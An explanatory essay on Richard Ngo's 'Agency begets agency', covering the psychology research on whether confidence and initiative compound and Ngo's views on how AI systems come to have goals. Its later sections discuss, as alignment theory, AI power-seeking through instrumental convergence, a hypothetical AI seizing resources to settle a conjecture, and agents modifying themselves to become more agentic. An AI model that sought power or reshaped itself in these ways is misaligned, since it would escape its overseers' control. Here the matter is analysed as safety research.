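# Richard Ngo's "Agency begets agency" and whether agency compounds in people and in AI systems

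## What does "Agency begets agency" argue?

*Agency begets agency* (2023) is a short essay on human motivation by Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Ngo argues that people who believe they can shape the world try to do so more often, succeed more often, and become more confident as a result. The essay does not discuss AI. Ngo explains his views on how AI systems come to pursue goals in other writings, some from 2019 and 2020 and others more recent.

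Ngo studied philosophy and computer science at Oxford, did graduate study at Cambridge, and then worked on safety at Google DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Richard Ngo*. He is now an independent researcher. He studies how smaller agents combine into larger ones, according to the MATS profile *Richard Ngo*.

The essay belongs to Ngo's twelve-part sequence *Replacing Fear*, which opened on 15 May 2023 with *From fear to excitement*. Ngo argues that fear holds people back more than any other emotion, and that most people could replace much of their fear-based motivation with excitement. The early posts describe fear and how to overcome it by building trust in oneself. *Agency begets agency* is the tenth post and falls in the final part of the sequence, which covers how to cultivate excitement.

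### How the loop works

Ngo defines agency as "the ability to try to shape the world". This definition is unusual because it requires only the ability to try. Neel Nanda's *What's Stopping You?*, an essay on the same theme, defines agency as "doing what is needed to achieve your goals". A person who makes a sensible attempt and fails has agency by Ngo's definition but falls short of Nanda's.

Ngo calls a sense of agency, or a person's belief that they can shape the world by trying, "in many cases a self-fulfilling prophecy". He thinks the hardest part of many things is finding the energy and initiative to start. If so, a person who believes they can start has already overcome most of the difficulty.

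A slower process then reinforces the belief. People who see themselves as agentic keep looking for opportunities and meet them with a "why not?" attitude, so they make more attempts, and some succeed. Each success is evidence that they are the sort of person who can make things happen, which strengthens that self-image and leads them to look for more opportunities.

Suppose a woman moves to a small town and misses playing chess. She thinks of herself as someone who gets things going, so when she notices that the library's reading room is empty on Thursday evenings, she thinks of starting a chess club. The librarian agrees, and seven people turn up. A month later the council announces that it will cut the evening bus that half the club takes home. Before the club she might have grumbled, but now she writes to a councillor and, when she gets no answer, takes forty signatures to the next meeting.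 The council keeps the Thursday bus. She now has two successes, and the second was harder to attempt than the first.

Her neighbour also plays chess and walks past the same library. He assumes that if people in the town wanted a chess club, there would already be one, so he never asks. He doesn't fail, but he also never finds out that the librarian would have said yes, so nothing corrects his low opinion of what he can do.

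Ngo describes only the case where this loop runs in a person's favour. If the librarian had refused and the council had ignored the petition, the same reasoning would have given the woman evidence against her own agency. The loop works only if enough attempts succeed and the main difficulty is getting started. Someone who lacks the skill, money or permission for a project can have plenty of initiative and still keep failing. Ngo's phrase "many cases" allows for such exceptions, but he does not say how many cases he means. Nor does he say how far one success changes a person's view of themselves, which is a question for psychological research.

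### Why most people lack a sense of agency

Ngo's first explanation for why more people aren't in such a rewarding loop is social pressure, especially in childhood. Children who do something unusual often meet criticism or ridicule, and they come to feel what Ngo calls learned helplessness about defying consensus. Psychologists use the term for the state of a person or animal that has stopped trying after finding that its efforts make no difference. Ngo thinks the pressure affects teenagers most, because they put a lot of effort into being liked and fitting in.

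Being willing to stand out does not fully solve the problem, because other people have reasons to discourage an attempt. One person's success can make others look bad, so they may belittle people who succeed, or mock anyone who cares enough about something to try hard at it, even before they succeed.

The other explanation is an intellectual view called epistemic modesty, which holds that people should give their own opinions little weight on most topics and defer to others. Ngo traces part of its appeal to the idea that markets are often efficient, meaning that nobody can consistently beat them. People then apply this idea to areas very unlike markets, such as founding a startup, doing research, thinking about politics or finding a partner. They conclude that they have no special reason to think the people who disagree with them are the ones who are wrong, and that an opportunity others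 have passed up probably has something wrong with it.

The neighbour made that last inference about the chess club. It keeps the loop from starting, because a thoroughly modest person sees the fact that an opportunity is still there as a reason to doubt it.

### The case against epistemic modesty

Ngo accepts that some people need more epistemic modesty than they have, but he thinks it is "strongly overrated" in general. He groups his reasons as epistemic, normative and social.

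The epistemic argument is about when to defer to other people's judgement. Its main point, which Ngo takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, is that the argument for efficient markets covers only errors that someone can exploit. When a share is underpriced, anyone who notices can profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up until it is right. But an outsider who spots a bad rule in a large organisation earns nothing by doing so, and the people who made the rule may lose nothing by keeping it. Ngo adds that bureaucrats, each responding to local incentives, can produce decisions that look foolish even to themselves. He cites examples from the COVID-19 pandemic, including policies on masks, lockdowns, vaccines and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible).

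The point about exploitability is sound, and it shows that we can't always infer that something isn't broken from the fact that nobody has fixed it. The pandemic examples are weaker support, because a list of official errors shows that authorities can be badly wrong, but not how often people who disagree with them are right. Many people who trusted their own judgement over the health authorities' in those years were wrong.

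A person who sees an error may also be unable to do anything about it. According to Yudkowsky, the errors that last longest are those that nobody gains by correcting, and a newcomer with a sense of agency may gain no more than anyone else. Ngo partly addresses this problem in a footnote, observing that what counts as exploitable depends on a person's values. He thinks effective altruists, who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, have found many improvements on traditional philanthropy. The gains were large by utilitarian standards, and they were still available because most donors were not looking for them.

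Ngo's normative argument is that modesty is often a very bad guide to choosing what to do, even where it gives the best predictions, because the largest rewards tend to come from defying consensus. Someone who backs an untested technology may be wrong more often than right, but "it only takes one win to make up for all the losses". He adds that a failed attempt to beat a consensus often teaches more than passively learning what everyone else knows.

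Suppose a venture costs $20,000 to attempt and has a 5 percent chance of paying $1,000,000. The average return is $50,000, so the average gain after the cost is $30,000. A forecaster should predict that any one such venture will fail, and would be right nineteen times in twenty. A person deciding whether to attempt it may still have good reason to go ahead. The example supports Ngo insofar as it shows that a modest prediction is compatible with bold action.

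Now suppose the founder has convinced herself that the chance is 5 percent when it is really 1 percent. The average return falls to $10,000, and each attempt loses $10,000 on average. The break-even chance is 2 percent, and few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance by introspection. This is a reason for modesty, because other capable people looked at the idea and declined it, which is some evidence about the odds. A high sense of agency could make the misjudgement more likely, since a person who has just had several successes is tempted to overestimate the next chance.

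Being able to survive repeated losses matters as much as having good odds. If the true chance of success is again 5 percent and the founder has $100,000 in savings, she can afford five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. She will probably lose all her savings, even though every bet was favourable. If every sum were ten times smaller, so that an attempt cost $2,000 and a win paid $100,000, the same savings would buy fifty attempts. The average total gain would still be $150,000, but the chance that all fifty fail would be only about 8 percent, and a single win would recover the full $100,000.

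Ngo makes his normative argument conditional on people being able to survive their losses, and presents it as an extension of an earlier post in the sequence, on scarcity and abundance. He writes that taking risks was a much worse idea when failure meant destitution or death, but that most people in Western countries now live in enough abundance that backing themselves is the better policy. That is true of many small attempts, such as asking a librarian for a room, where little is lost if the answer is no. For ventures that consume years of income, it is true for only some Westerners. It is not true for a parent with no savings, for example, or a migrant whose right to stay depends on a job.

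Ngo makes the social argument in only two sentences. He suspects that much of the impulse towards epistemic modesty comes from status regulation, in which people fear the social consequences of seeming arrogant. Where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true, so this cannot refute epistemic modesty by itself, but it does weaken one of the best pieces of evidence for it. If many people hold back for fear of looking presumptuous, an opportunity that nobody has taken may have nothing wrong with it. Ngo concludes that being less afraid of social judgement is an "exploitable inefficiency", open to anyone willing to do the emotional work. This also partly answers the difficulty about errors that nobody gains by correcting, since some of them persist only because correcting them is embarrassing.

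### Three attitudes that help

Ngo does not expect these arguments to convert many people. He hopes they will help readers notice counterexamples, so that when an acquaintance succeeds at something wildly ambitious, they think "that could be me" instead of sinking into jealousy. He also wants readers to be able to see the world, at times, as badly run and in need of their help. He warns against seeing it that way all the time, because anger and despair tend to produce bad decisions. He recommends three background attitudes for readers who would like to move faster.

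One is a positive-sum mindset, which rests on how much safer and richer the world has become over history. People who understand that history find it easier to believe in further improvement, and they see that it works best by creating new wealth, without taking from others. This mindset is also relevant to the social pressure Ngo described earlier, since a neighbour's success is less threatening when it does not come at one's own expense.

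Another is definite optimism. A definite optimist makes plans to build a better future, encouraged by how many people have changed the world through deliberate plans, while an indefinite optimist expects the future to go well but sees no need, or no way, to contribute. Ngo thinks social arrangements are especially open to deliberate change because they consist only of people's expectations about conventions and are less fixed than they look. The chess club, for example, existed once eight people expected one another to come on Thursdays.

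The last of these is belief in a heavy-tailed world, where a few extreme outcomes account for most of the total. Ngo's model is venture capital, where the biggest successes make up almost all the returns, and he thinks the best ways of improving the world are likewise far better than typical ones. The normative argument depends on this belief for its large prize, but the belief fits poorly with the loop because most attempts in a heavy-tailed world return little. The founder with five attempts had a 77 percent chance of failing every time, and five failures are poor evidence that one is the sort of person who makes things happen. Frequent small wins strengthen a sense of agency more than rare enormous ones, so someone who follows both parts of Ngo's advice should probably build confidence on low-stakes attempts before risking much on a long shot.

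### Ngo's caveats

Ngo is more cautious about these claims than the essay's confident tone suggests. In the introduction to the sequence, *Replacing fear*, he warns that he offers little defence or evidence for many of his psychological claims, that they rest mostly on his own experience, and that readers should not take his word for them. He also invokes the "law of equal and opposite advice", by which some readers should do the exact opposite of what he recommends. He made a similar point in a 2025 comment, writing that many academics should be less careful in their thinking and many users of the forum LessWrong should be more careful. In the same discussion he said that extremely strong drives to change the world, such as Elon Musk's, typically come from emotional dysregulation, with fear underneath. On that view, great ambition does not show that someone has the excitement-based motivation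 he was trying to encourage.

Others had already worried about who hears such advice. In *"Agency" needs nuance*, Evie Cottrell (2022) qualified her earlier praise of agency after seeing it become a way to gain status among effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). She feared that encouraging agency indiscriminately would license people to break social norms and let dominant individuals monopolise resources. The *New York Times* later ran a guest essay against the fashion for being "high-agency", and Cate Hall (2026) replied in *Agency is for sociopaths* that its objection was like refusing to get strong for fear of being mistaken for a bodybuilder. Ngo's definition doesn't settle the dispute, since the ability to try to shape the world can serve any purpose.

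Ngo suggests that readers who are unsure which advice they need check whether the ideas work for them. This is a reasonable way to choose a habit, but it is a poor test of the loop because a reader who adopts the attitude and then does well cannot tell whether the new self-image caused the success or whether talent, money or luck caused both the success and the confidence.

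## Does a sense of agency reinforce itself in people?

Ngo's loop works only if believing in themselves helps people do better, and doing better makes them believe in themselves more. Psychologists have tested these two claims separately and found much stronger evidence for the second.

Most of this research is about self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out a given task. This is narrower than the sense of agency Ngo describes, because it varies by task. A surgeon can be confident about operating but not about giving a wedding speech. But Bandura also thought that people and their circumstances shape each other, which he called reciprocal determinism. Ngo's loop is an example of this.

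### Confidence and performance

Researchers try to separate the effect of confidence from that of talent by following the same people over many attempts. They check whether each person does better when they feel more confident than usual.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) pooled studies of this kind and found a correlation of 0.23 between self-efficacy and later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who practise a task tend to improve and grow more confident at the same time, which produces a correlation even if confidence has no effect on performance. When Sitzmann and Yeo controlled for this steady trend, the correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The same control reduced the correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy only from 0.40 to 0.30.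 They concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance.

Confidence may even make people perform worse. In 2001 and 2002 the psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues reported that a rise in a person's self-efficacy could lower their next performance. One explanation is that people who feel sure they will reach a goal put less effort into it. For example, a student who feels ready for an exam might stop revising early. Bandura disputed the finding, but others have seen the same pattern. In *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006), people practised an air traffic control task repeatedly, and each person tended to do worse when they were more confident about it.

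These results are less damaging to Ngo's loop than they look. Everyone in an air traffic control experiment does the task, so confidence can only affect how well they do it, whereas Ngo's argument is mainly about whether people start. The woman who founded the chess club may have been no better at running one than her neighbour would have been, but she asked the librarian and he didn't. To test that part of the loop, researchers need to study people who can choose not to start.

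### Learned helplessness

The finding that confidence mostly follows success also fits a change in how psychologists explain learned helplessness, which Ngo thinks social pressure instils in children. *From helplessness to controllability* recounts the early experiments, in which dogs heard a tone followed by a shock 64 times. The experimenters later put them in a box where they could end a shock by jumping a small hurdle. Most never learned to do so, though other dogs learned it easily. The psychologists Steven Maier and Martin Seligman concluded that the first group had learned that their actions made no difference.

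In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. They now think passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and that animals instead learn that they have control. According to *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review that applies this research to housing, detecting control turns on neural circuits that suppress helplessness and encourage further attempts.

If the same is true of people's everyday ambitions, someone who never tries anything unusual may have had little experience of changing things, rather than having had their agency trained out of them. In that case, they would need to try something and see it work. Removing the social pressure or giving them a good argument against epistemic modesty would not be enough.

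The comparison between electric shocks and school was already loose in Ngo's essay, though. The dogs could do nothing to prevent the shocks, but a teenager whose classmates mock her clothes can often stop the mockery by dressing as they do, so she learns that conforming works. Ngo may well be right that ridicule makes people conform, but that is closer to ordinary punishment than to learned helplessness.

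### Initiative at work in Dresden

Frese, Garst and Fay (2007), in *Making Things Happen*, measured personal initiative, which is closer to Ngo's subject. It means starting things without being told to, preparing for future problems and opportunities, and persisting when obstacles appear. Their participants lived in Dresden just after German reunification, when nearly every company was changing its technology or organisation. They analysed four rounds of data, from 1991 to 1995, on 268 people who had work throughout.

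The researchers measured initiative through interviews rather than relying on people's opinions of their own. Interviewers described a problem, such as being thrown out of one's apartment, and asked for a solution. They then gave a reason why that solution would fail, asked for another, and counted how many obstacles the person could get past. Questionnaires measured the closest thing in the study to a sense of agency, "control orientation", which combines wanting control at work, expecting to have it and feeling able to use it.

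People with more control and complexity in their jobs had a stronger control orientation, and people with that orientation showed more initiative. Those who showed more initiative in 1991 had more control and complexity at work four years later. One supervisor spent weekends learning English, though he had no immediate use for it, and later got more demanding tasks because he knew the language. A security guard from the group with consistently low initiative would go on a course "if I were sent".

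A common objection to advice about agency is that success stories leave out the people who tried and failed. The same objection applies to this study, because its analysis excluded anyone who was out of work in any of the four rounds. Of the 471 participants with jobs in late 1990, 57 had none by September 1991. If some of them had shown plenty of initiative and lost their jobs anyway, the study would overstate how much initiative helps. The study also didn't assign initiative at random, so some other change in people's lives could have raised both their initiative and their prospects.

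### How much each round adds

Each gain in agency could lead to another, and the total could still level off soon. Suppose that each gain is g times the one before, where g is the loop gain. If g is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total approaches 2. For any g below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g), so a g of 0.8 gives 5. Growth is unbounded only if g is 1 or more. This model is only an illustration, and Ngo does not offer one like it.

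The Dresden results allow a rough estimate of g. Frese and colleagues estimated how strongly each factor affected the next over the four years, in standard deviations:

| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Control and complexity at work on control orientation | 0.41 |
| Control orientation on initiative | 0.34 |
| Initiative on later control and complexity at work | 0.20 |
| Control orientation directly on later control and complexity at work | 0.31 |

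Control orientation improves a person's job directly (0.31) and through initiative (0.34 × 0.20, or about 0.07), for a total effect of about 0.38. The job's effect on control orientation is 0.41, and multiplying the two effects gives a g of about 0.15. By the formula, an initial gain of 1 would grow to about 1.18.

Gains in control orientation also fade. About half of a difference persisted by itself over the four years, and another 0.15 came back through the job, so someone who scored one unit higher in 1991 would score about 0.65 higher in 1995. On these figures, the loop slows the decline but does not make control orientation grow. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out changes in initiative and in jobs that last longer than four years. It could also be too high because the study measured the job's effect on control orientation within a single round, where it is harder to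 tell cause from effect.

### Training people to take initiative

The best evidence that initiative causes success comes from a randomised trial in Lomé, Togo. *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) reports the results for 1,500 small business owners, split into three equal groups. One group was offered training in personal initiative, another was offered a standard course in subjects such as accounting and marketing, and the third was offered no training. Both courses had 36 hours of classes followed by four monthly visits from a trainer, so any difference between their results is unlikely to come from one group getting more attention.

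Over the next two and a half years, initiative training raised monthly profits by 30 percent, or about $60, compared with the untrained group. The standard course raised them by 11 percent, which was not statistically significant. Owners who took the initiative course introduced more new products, and these were more often their own ideas than copies of a neighbour's. The course cost $756 a person and paid for itself in about a year.

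The researchers assigned people to groups at random and counted everyone they could trace in each group, however badly their businesses did. This removes much of the worry that failures are missing from the results. But the course taught goal-setting, planning and how to learn from setbacks as well as a proactive attitude, so the trial doesn't show that thinking of oneself as agentic would be enough.

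Campos, Frese and colleagues (2025) followed up after seven years in *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success*. The average effect on monthly profits had risen from $64 in the first two years to $91. It had grown from $65 to $148 for men but dropped from $61 to $39 for women, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Success seems to have come before confidence. At two years the training had raised men's profits but not their self-efficacy, which showed a rise only at seven years. The researchers suggest that men may have entered a self-reinforcing cycle in which success gave them the confidence to invest more. That is plausible, but the men had also built up much more equipment and other capital, and reinvested profits can compound even if the owner's confidence doesn't change. The researchers could not separate the two causes. Even if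 confidence explained all the growth, an effect that reaches 2.3 times its early size implies a g of only about 0.56, well short of runaway growth.

The women's results are harder to reconcile with a self-reinforcing loop driven by attitude. Their initiative had risen more than the men's in the first two years, but their profits did not keep growing. Many of them sold food or clothing or worked as hairdressers, and these trades may have offered less room to expand, though the researchers could not confirm that explanation.

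Attempts to repeat the Togo result have been less successful. A trial with 2,000 women in Ethiopia found no evidence that initiative training improved their businesses. According to *Soft Skills Training for Entrepreneurship and Workforce Development* (2025), a brief from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, the Ethiopian training was far cheaper than Togo's and had no follow-up visits. Ubfal, Arraiz and Beuermann (2020), in *The Impact of Soft Skills Training for Entrepreneurs in Jamaica*, found early business gains among 945 entrepreneurs, mostly for men, but these had vanished a year after training. The participants still persevered more after setbacks in a test with real rewards.

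In *Training Entrepreneurs*, McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) combined the trials of psychological training and estimated that it raised profits by an average of 14 percent (95 percent confidence interval −0.7 to 28.7). Their estimate for standard business training was 10.7 percent, so the large advantage in Togo may not be typical. They also suspect that psychological training does less for people who are already proactive. If so, the readers most attracted to Ngo's essay may gain the least from it.

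### Other areas of life, and the costs of initiative

A person who gains agency at work may not gain it elsewhere. Nanda describes agency as relative to a person's context and defaults, and found it surprisingly hard to turn down a fourth year at university when most of his friends were staying on. Frese and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between self-efficacy at work and general self-efficacy, which suggests that the two overlap only partly. In Togo, owners who took the initiative course improved their ordinary business practices almost as much as those whose course taught them directly, so the training did transfer, although all of the transfer was within their businesses.

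Initiative can also annoy people. Frese and colleagues warn that coworkers may find a person with a lot of it tiring, since each new idea disrupts somebody's routine. They also warn that initiative may even harm performance in jobs designed around simple, fixed tasks. But *Reciprocal Effects of Follower Proactivity and LMX* (2014), a study of newcomers at a large car manufacturer, found that initiative improved their relationships with their supervisors, which in turn led to more initiative.

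Some critics go further and say that agency goes with ruthlessness. An August 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast suggested that selection bias may exaggerate the connection. A founder who mistreats people is more likely to make the news than a woman who saves a bus route. Agency also need not mean boldness. Hall's *Can You Just Do Things?* defines it as the capacity to see and act on all the freedom that life offers, and that includes the freedom to drop a plan because it would hurt someone.

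The personal harms are harder to measure. In Togo, initiative training did not make businesses more likely to close, and the extra profits were not offset by lower wages from other work, so there is little sign that it pushed people into ruinous risks. But the seven-year survey did not cover household spending or how the owners' children were doing, so it could not detect harm to their families.

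## How does Ngo think AI systems become agents?

The people in these studies already had goals, and the researchers asked what helped them act. Ngo asks whether a very capable AI system would have goals at all. It might instead be a tool AI, which does what people ask without goals of its own. He compares such a system to a calculator, which does sums without any desire to do them. In 2019 he criticized a popular argument that advanced AI systems must be more than tools.

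### The argument from coherence

The argument comes from decision theory, where an agent is coherent if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average weighted by probability. An agent with incoherent preferences can end up paying and getting nothing in return. Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimisation would remove such obvious waste, so we should expect very capable AI systems to look coherent. Others went further and concluded that a coherent AI would relentlessly pursue some goal.

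In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, which leaves her $150 poorer. If she cares only about which city she is in, her payments imply that San Jose is worth at least $50 more to her than San Francisco, Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley. San Francisco would then have to be worth at least $150 more to her than itself, which is impossible.

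This contradiction appears only if her preferences are about world-states, Ngo's term for snapshots of the world at a single instant. They might instead be about world-trajectories, which are whole histories of the world. If she prefers histories in which she travels in a circle, paying to do so is consistent with her preferences. Ngo credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the general point that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function over trajectories. We can always construct one that gives the highest score to exactly those histories in which the agent behaved as it did.

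No theorem requires an agent to care about states, and many ordinary aims are about trajectories. If an author wants somebody to read her book every year for a thousand years, you can't tell from any single snapshot whether she succeeded. It is also hard to judge the traveller by states, because she never returns to quite the same one. She is older and remembers the trip, and we call her choices wasteful because we have decided that these differences don't matter.

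Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to how real systems will behave, and that it is better to talk about goal-directedness, which is admittedly a matter of judgement. He later added a note saying that he had lost confidence in the post's two definitions of coherence but still agreed with its overall argument.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. She imagines an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to make its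 preferences consistent. Its makers have a similar reason, and competition from less wasteful systems would also favour consistency.

Grace expects such repairs to leave a system's aims roughly unchanged but make it pursue them more effectively. She therefore thinks coherence pulls systems towards goal-directedness, though she does not know how strongly. She observes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

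Ngo commented on Grace's essay that his objection was more that nobody knew what the claim meant than that she was wrong. To say that a real system maximises expected utility, we would need to know which of its internal features count as preferences. He compared expected utility to health points in video games, where a character dies at zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but real health is not a number of points. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should use health points to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that this would help with such decisions, but said it would not help anyone design an artificial liver.

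Grace is right that an incentive can change the odds without ruling anything out, and we can see the waste in her gym example without a full theory of preferences. But the example assumes that the assistant already wants things. In the same discussion, Grace and Shah agreed that her argument explains how a system with weak goals might develop strong ones. It doesn't explain why an intelligent system would have any goals at all, so it doesn't answer that part of Ngo's doubt.

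### Six traits of an agent

In a 2020 report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Ngo tried to say more precisely what having goals involves. AGI means AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. One reason to worry about it is instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Ngo argued that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous power-seeking only in systems with what he called goal-directed agency. Such systems have large-scale goals and pursue the means to them even when the outcomes are extreme.

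A system can also be good at something without having it as a goal. Insects form complex societies because evolution gave them suitable instincts, and no insect needs to want a society. For the same reason, we can't read an AI's goals off the task its designers built it to do. Ngo looked instead at the kind of thinking that goal-directed behaviour requires, and identified six traits:

| Trait | What the system does | What a lack of it might look like |
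|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A sophisticated physics model that leaves itself out of its picture of the world |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever plans which subproblem to solve next |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever the result |
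| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Puts its whole effort behind the plan it judges best | A person torn between two desires |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

Coherence here means unity of purpose, which is different from the decision-theoretic sense. Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers around traffic. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Ngo offered the list as a starting point and did not claim it was complete.

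Scale was the hardest trait to pin down. One reader objected that even a modest goal could be dangerous, because an AI told to settle a mathematical conjecture might turn the solar system into computer hardware to make sure of the answer. Ngo replied that this objection leaves out how the AI gets its goal. An AI that is rewarded for solving maths problems, but never has a chance to seize more resources during training, might learn to solve problems by any means possible or to solve them by thinking.

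He compared this to getting a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but most people don't think of their goal as maximising the probability of getting coffee. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad term, because he meant something that depends on how an agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. He was unsure which way of thinking AI training would produce.

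### Why agency needs selection

Ngo's main claim in the report is that agency is a set of capabilities that a system has to develop during training, and that it "won't arise without selection for it". He thinks intelligence makes the six traits easier to acquire, but that how agentic an AI becomes depends on its training regime, meaning the tasks, environment and feedback its developers use. He could imagine language models becoming able to answer questions that no human can, while having none of the six traits. Similarly, the human visual system does very useful processing but has little in the way of goals.

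He supports this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research is hard for people and wanting things is easy, so the paradox suggests that an AI scientist might be easier to build than an AI with humanlike desires. Understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us because our ancestors needed to do both. But the paradox is weak evidence for the selection claim, because it is about how hard an ability is to build on purpose, and the worry is that goals might appear as a by-product of training for something else.

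Even so, Ngo gives reasons to expect agentic AI. Humans developed general intelligence by coping with an open-ended environment, and developers might produce AGI in a similar way. They could train a system in a complex simulated world with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn reward more likely. Systems that consider the long-term effects of their actions will usually do better in such a world, so training will favour them. Competition between systems would favour flexible, far-sighted planning even more, although Ngo notes that interaction among humans also produced altruism.

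Demand is also likely to make AI systems more agentic, because an AI that aims to help its users understand the world may be more useful than one that only answers their questions accurately. If several training regimes could produce AGI, Ngo expects economic pressure to favour those that produce the most agentic systems, at least until alignment problems become serious.

These arguments are compatible with the selection claim because they give reasons to think developers will select for agency. His remaining argument is harder to reconcile with it, because developers can't train a system on tasks that last for decades or span the world, so training can't select directly for goals of that size. But Ngo thinks goals learned on small tasks will probably generalise to large ones. Evolution never selected our ancestors for caring about the distant future, yet some people hope to influence the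 world centuries from now. Similarly, an AI rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. If so, selecting for a weak version of a trait could be enough to produce a strong one.

### How an AI's agency might compound

Agency could also feed on itself in several ways, but Ngo asserts only one of them outright. In the 2020 report, he says that an agent that can modify itself has an incentive to become more agentic, because that would help it achieve its goals. He adds that humans already try to modify themselves this way, to a limited extent. He believes the idea came from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, though he could not find the source.

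Ngo calls this a type of recursive improvement, in which an AI's improvements help it improve further. But he makes only a brief point about incentives and does not estimate the size of the gains. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the loop gain could be well below 1 and the process would level off. An agent also needs some self-awareness and ability to plan before it can see any benefit in changing itself. Self-modification could therefore strengthen existing agency but not create it, and the same is true of the pull that Grace describes.

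This is the closest the report comes to the idea in the title of Ngo's 2023 essay, "Agency begets agency", but the mechanisms are different. The founder of the chess club attempted more because success changed what she believed about herself, whereas an AI that rewrites its own planning software could become more agentic without any change in its confidence.

Kokotajlo describes another way agency might compound. He compares agents to fire, which turns heat and fuel into more heat and so ignites more fuel. An agent uses data, money and power to make plans, and successful plans bring it more of all three. Ngo does not make this argument, though he agrees that resources help an agent carry out large-scale plans.

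The fire comparison explains how an agent might become more powerful, which is different from becoming more agentic in Ngo's sense. The 2020 report mentions an AI that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. Its wealth could compound for years while its self-awareness and the scale of its goals stayed the same. Kokotajlo says his account does not fully capture the ordinary idea of agency.

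Agency could also compound if training a system in some of the traits brought others with it. Ngo does not claim this in his report, and he expects some systems to score very high on some traits and very low on others. A complex environment may favour planning, scale and flexibility together without any of them having to cause the others. Yudkowsky thinks the abilities behind these traits are much harder to separate than Ngo expects.

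### The argument with Yudkowsky

In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that people might build AI systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. For example, an AI trained only to prove theorems might far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals about the real world. Human brains evolved to survive in a harsh environment and compete for status, with very little pressure to do science, so abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning tasks but was not very agentic.

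Yudkowsky replied that training a system to drive red cars very well would bring it very close to being able to drive blue ones. In his view, proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world also draw on shared patterns of problem-solving. He allowed that a superhuman theorem-prover might not be agentic, but he thought science was riskier because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He also argued that an AI that made plans only for hypothetical situations would become dangerous as soon as someone described the actual world to it as a hypothetical.

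Ngo answered that a system's ability to reason about affecting the world can be weak or strong, depending on its training. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. When it runs for a month, it forgets what it is doing because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky pointed out that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, but said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little. He had a "fairly strong" expectation that an AI would not learn to model itself without considerable pressure to do so.

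Neither example settles much. Handling longer passages of text is very different from having larger ambitions. GPT-3 showed that some reasoning is possible without much agency, but it was far less capable than the systems they were arguing about. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on language models, so agency in newer models is consistent with Ngo's selection claim but doesn't test it. Testing it would require checking whether agency appears in capable systems that nobody has trained for it.

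Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the argument later that month in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Ngo suggested that the range from less to more intelligent animals shows how a mind can move gradually from memorising patterns to understanding the world abstractly. Yudkowsky replied that someone could believe this and still doubt that systems built like GPT would get as far as humans.

In March 2022 Ngo told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that he and Yudkowsky agreed more than their debate suggested. The better a system is at working out the steps towards a goal, the less natural it is for the system to make an exception for humans in that kind of reasoning. Ngo accepted that this exception would be extremely hard to maintain in highly superintelligent systems. He doubted this was true of systems slightly or even significantly better than people at a wide range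 of tasks. He hoped that AI would surpass humans at useful work such as research before it surpassed them at seeking power.

### Goals as a coalition

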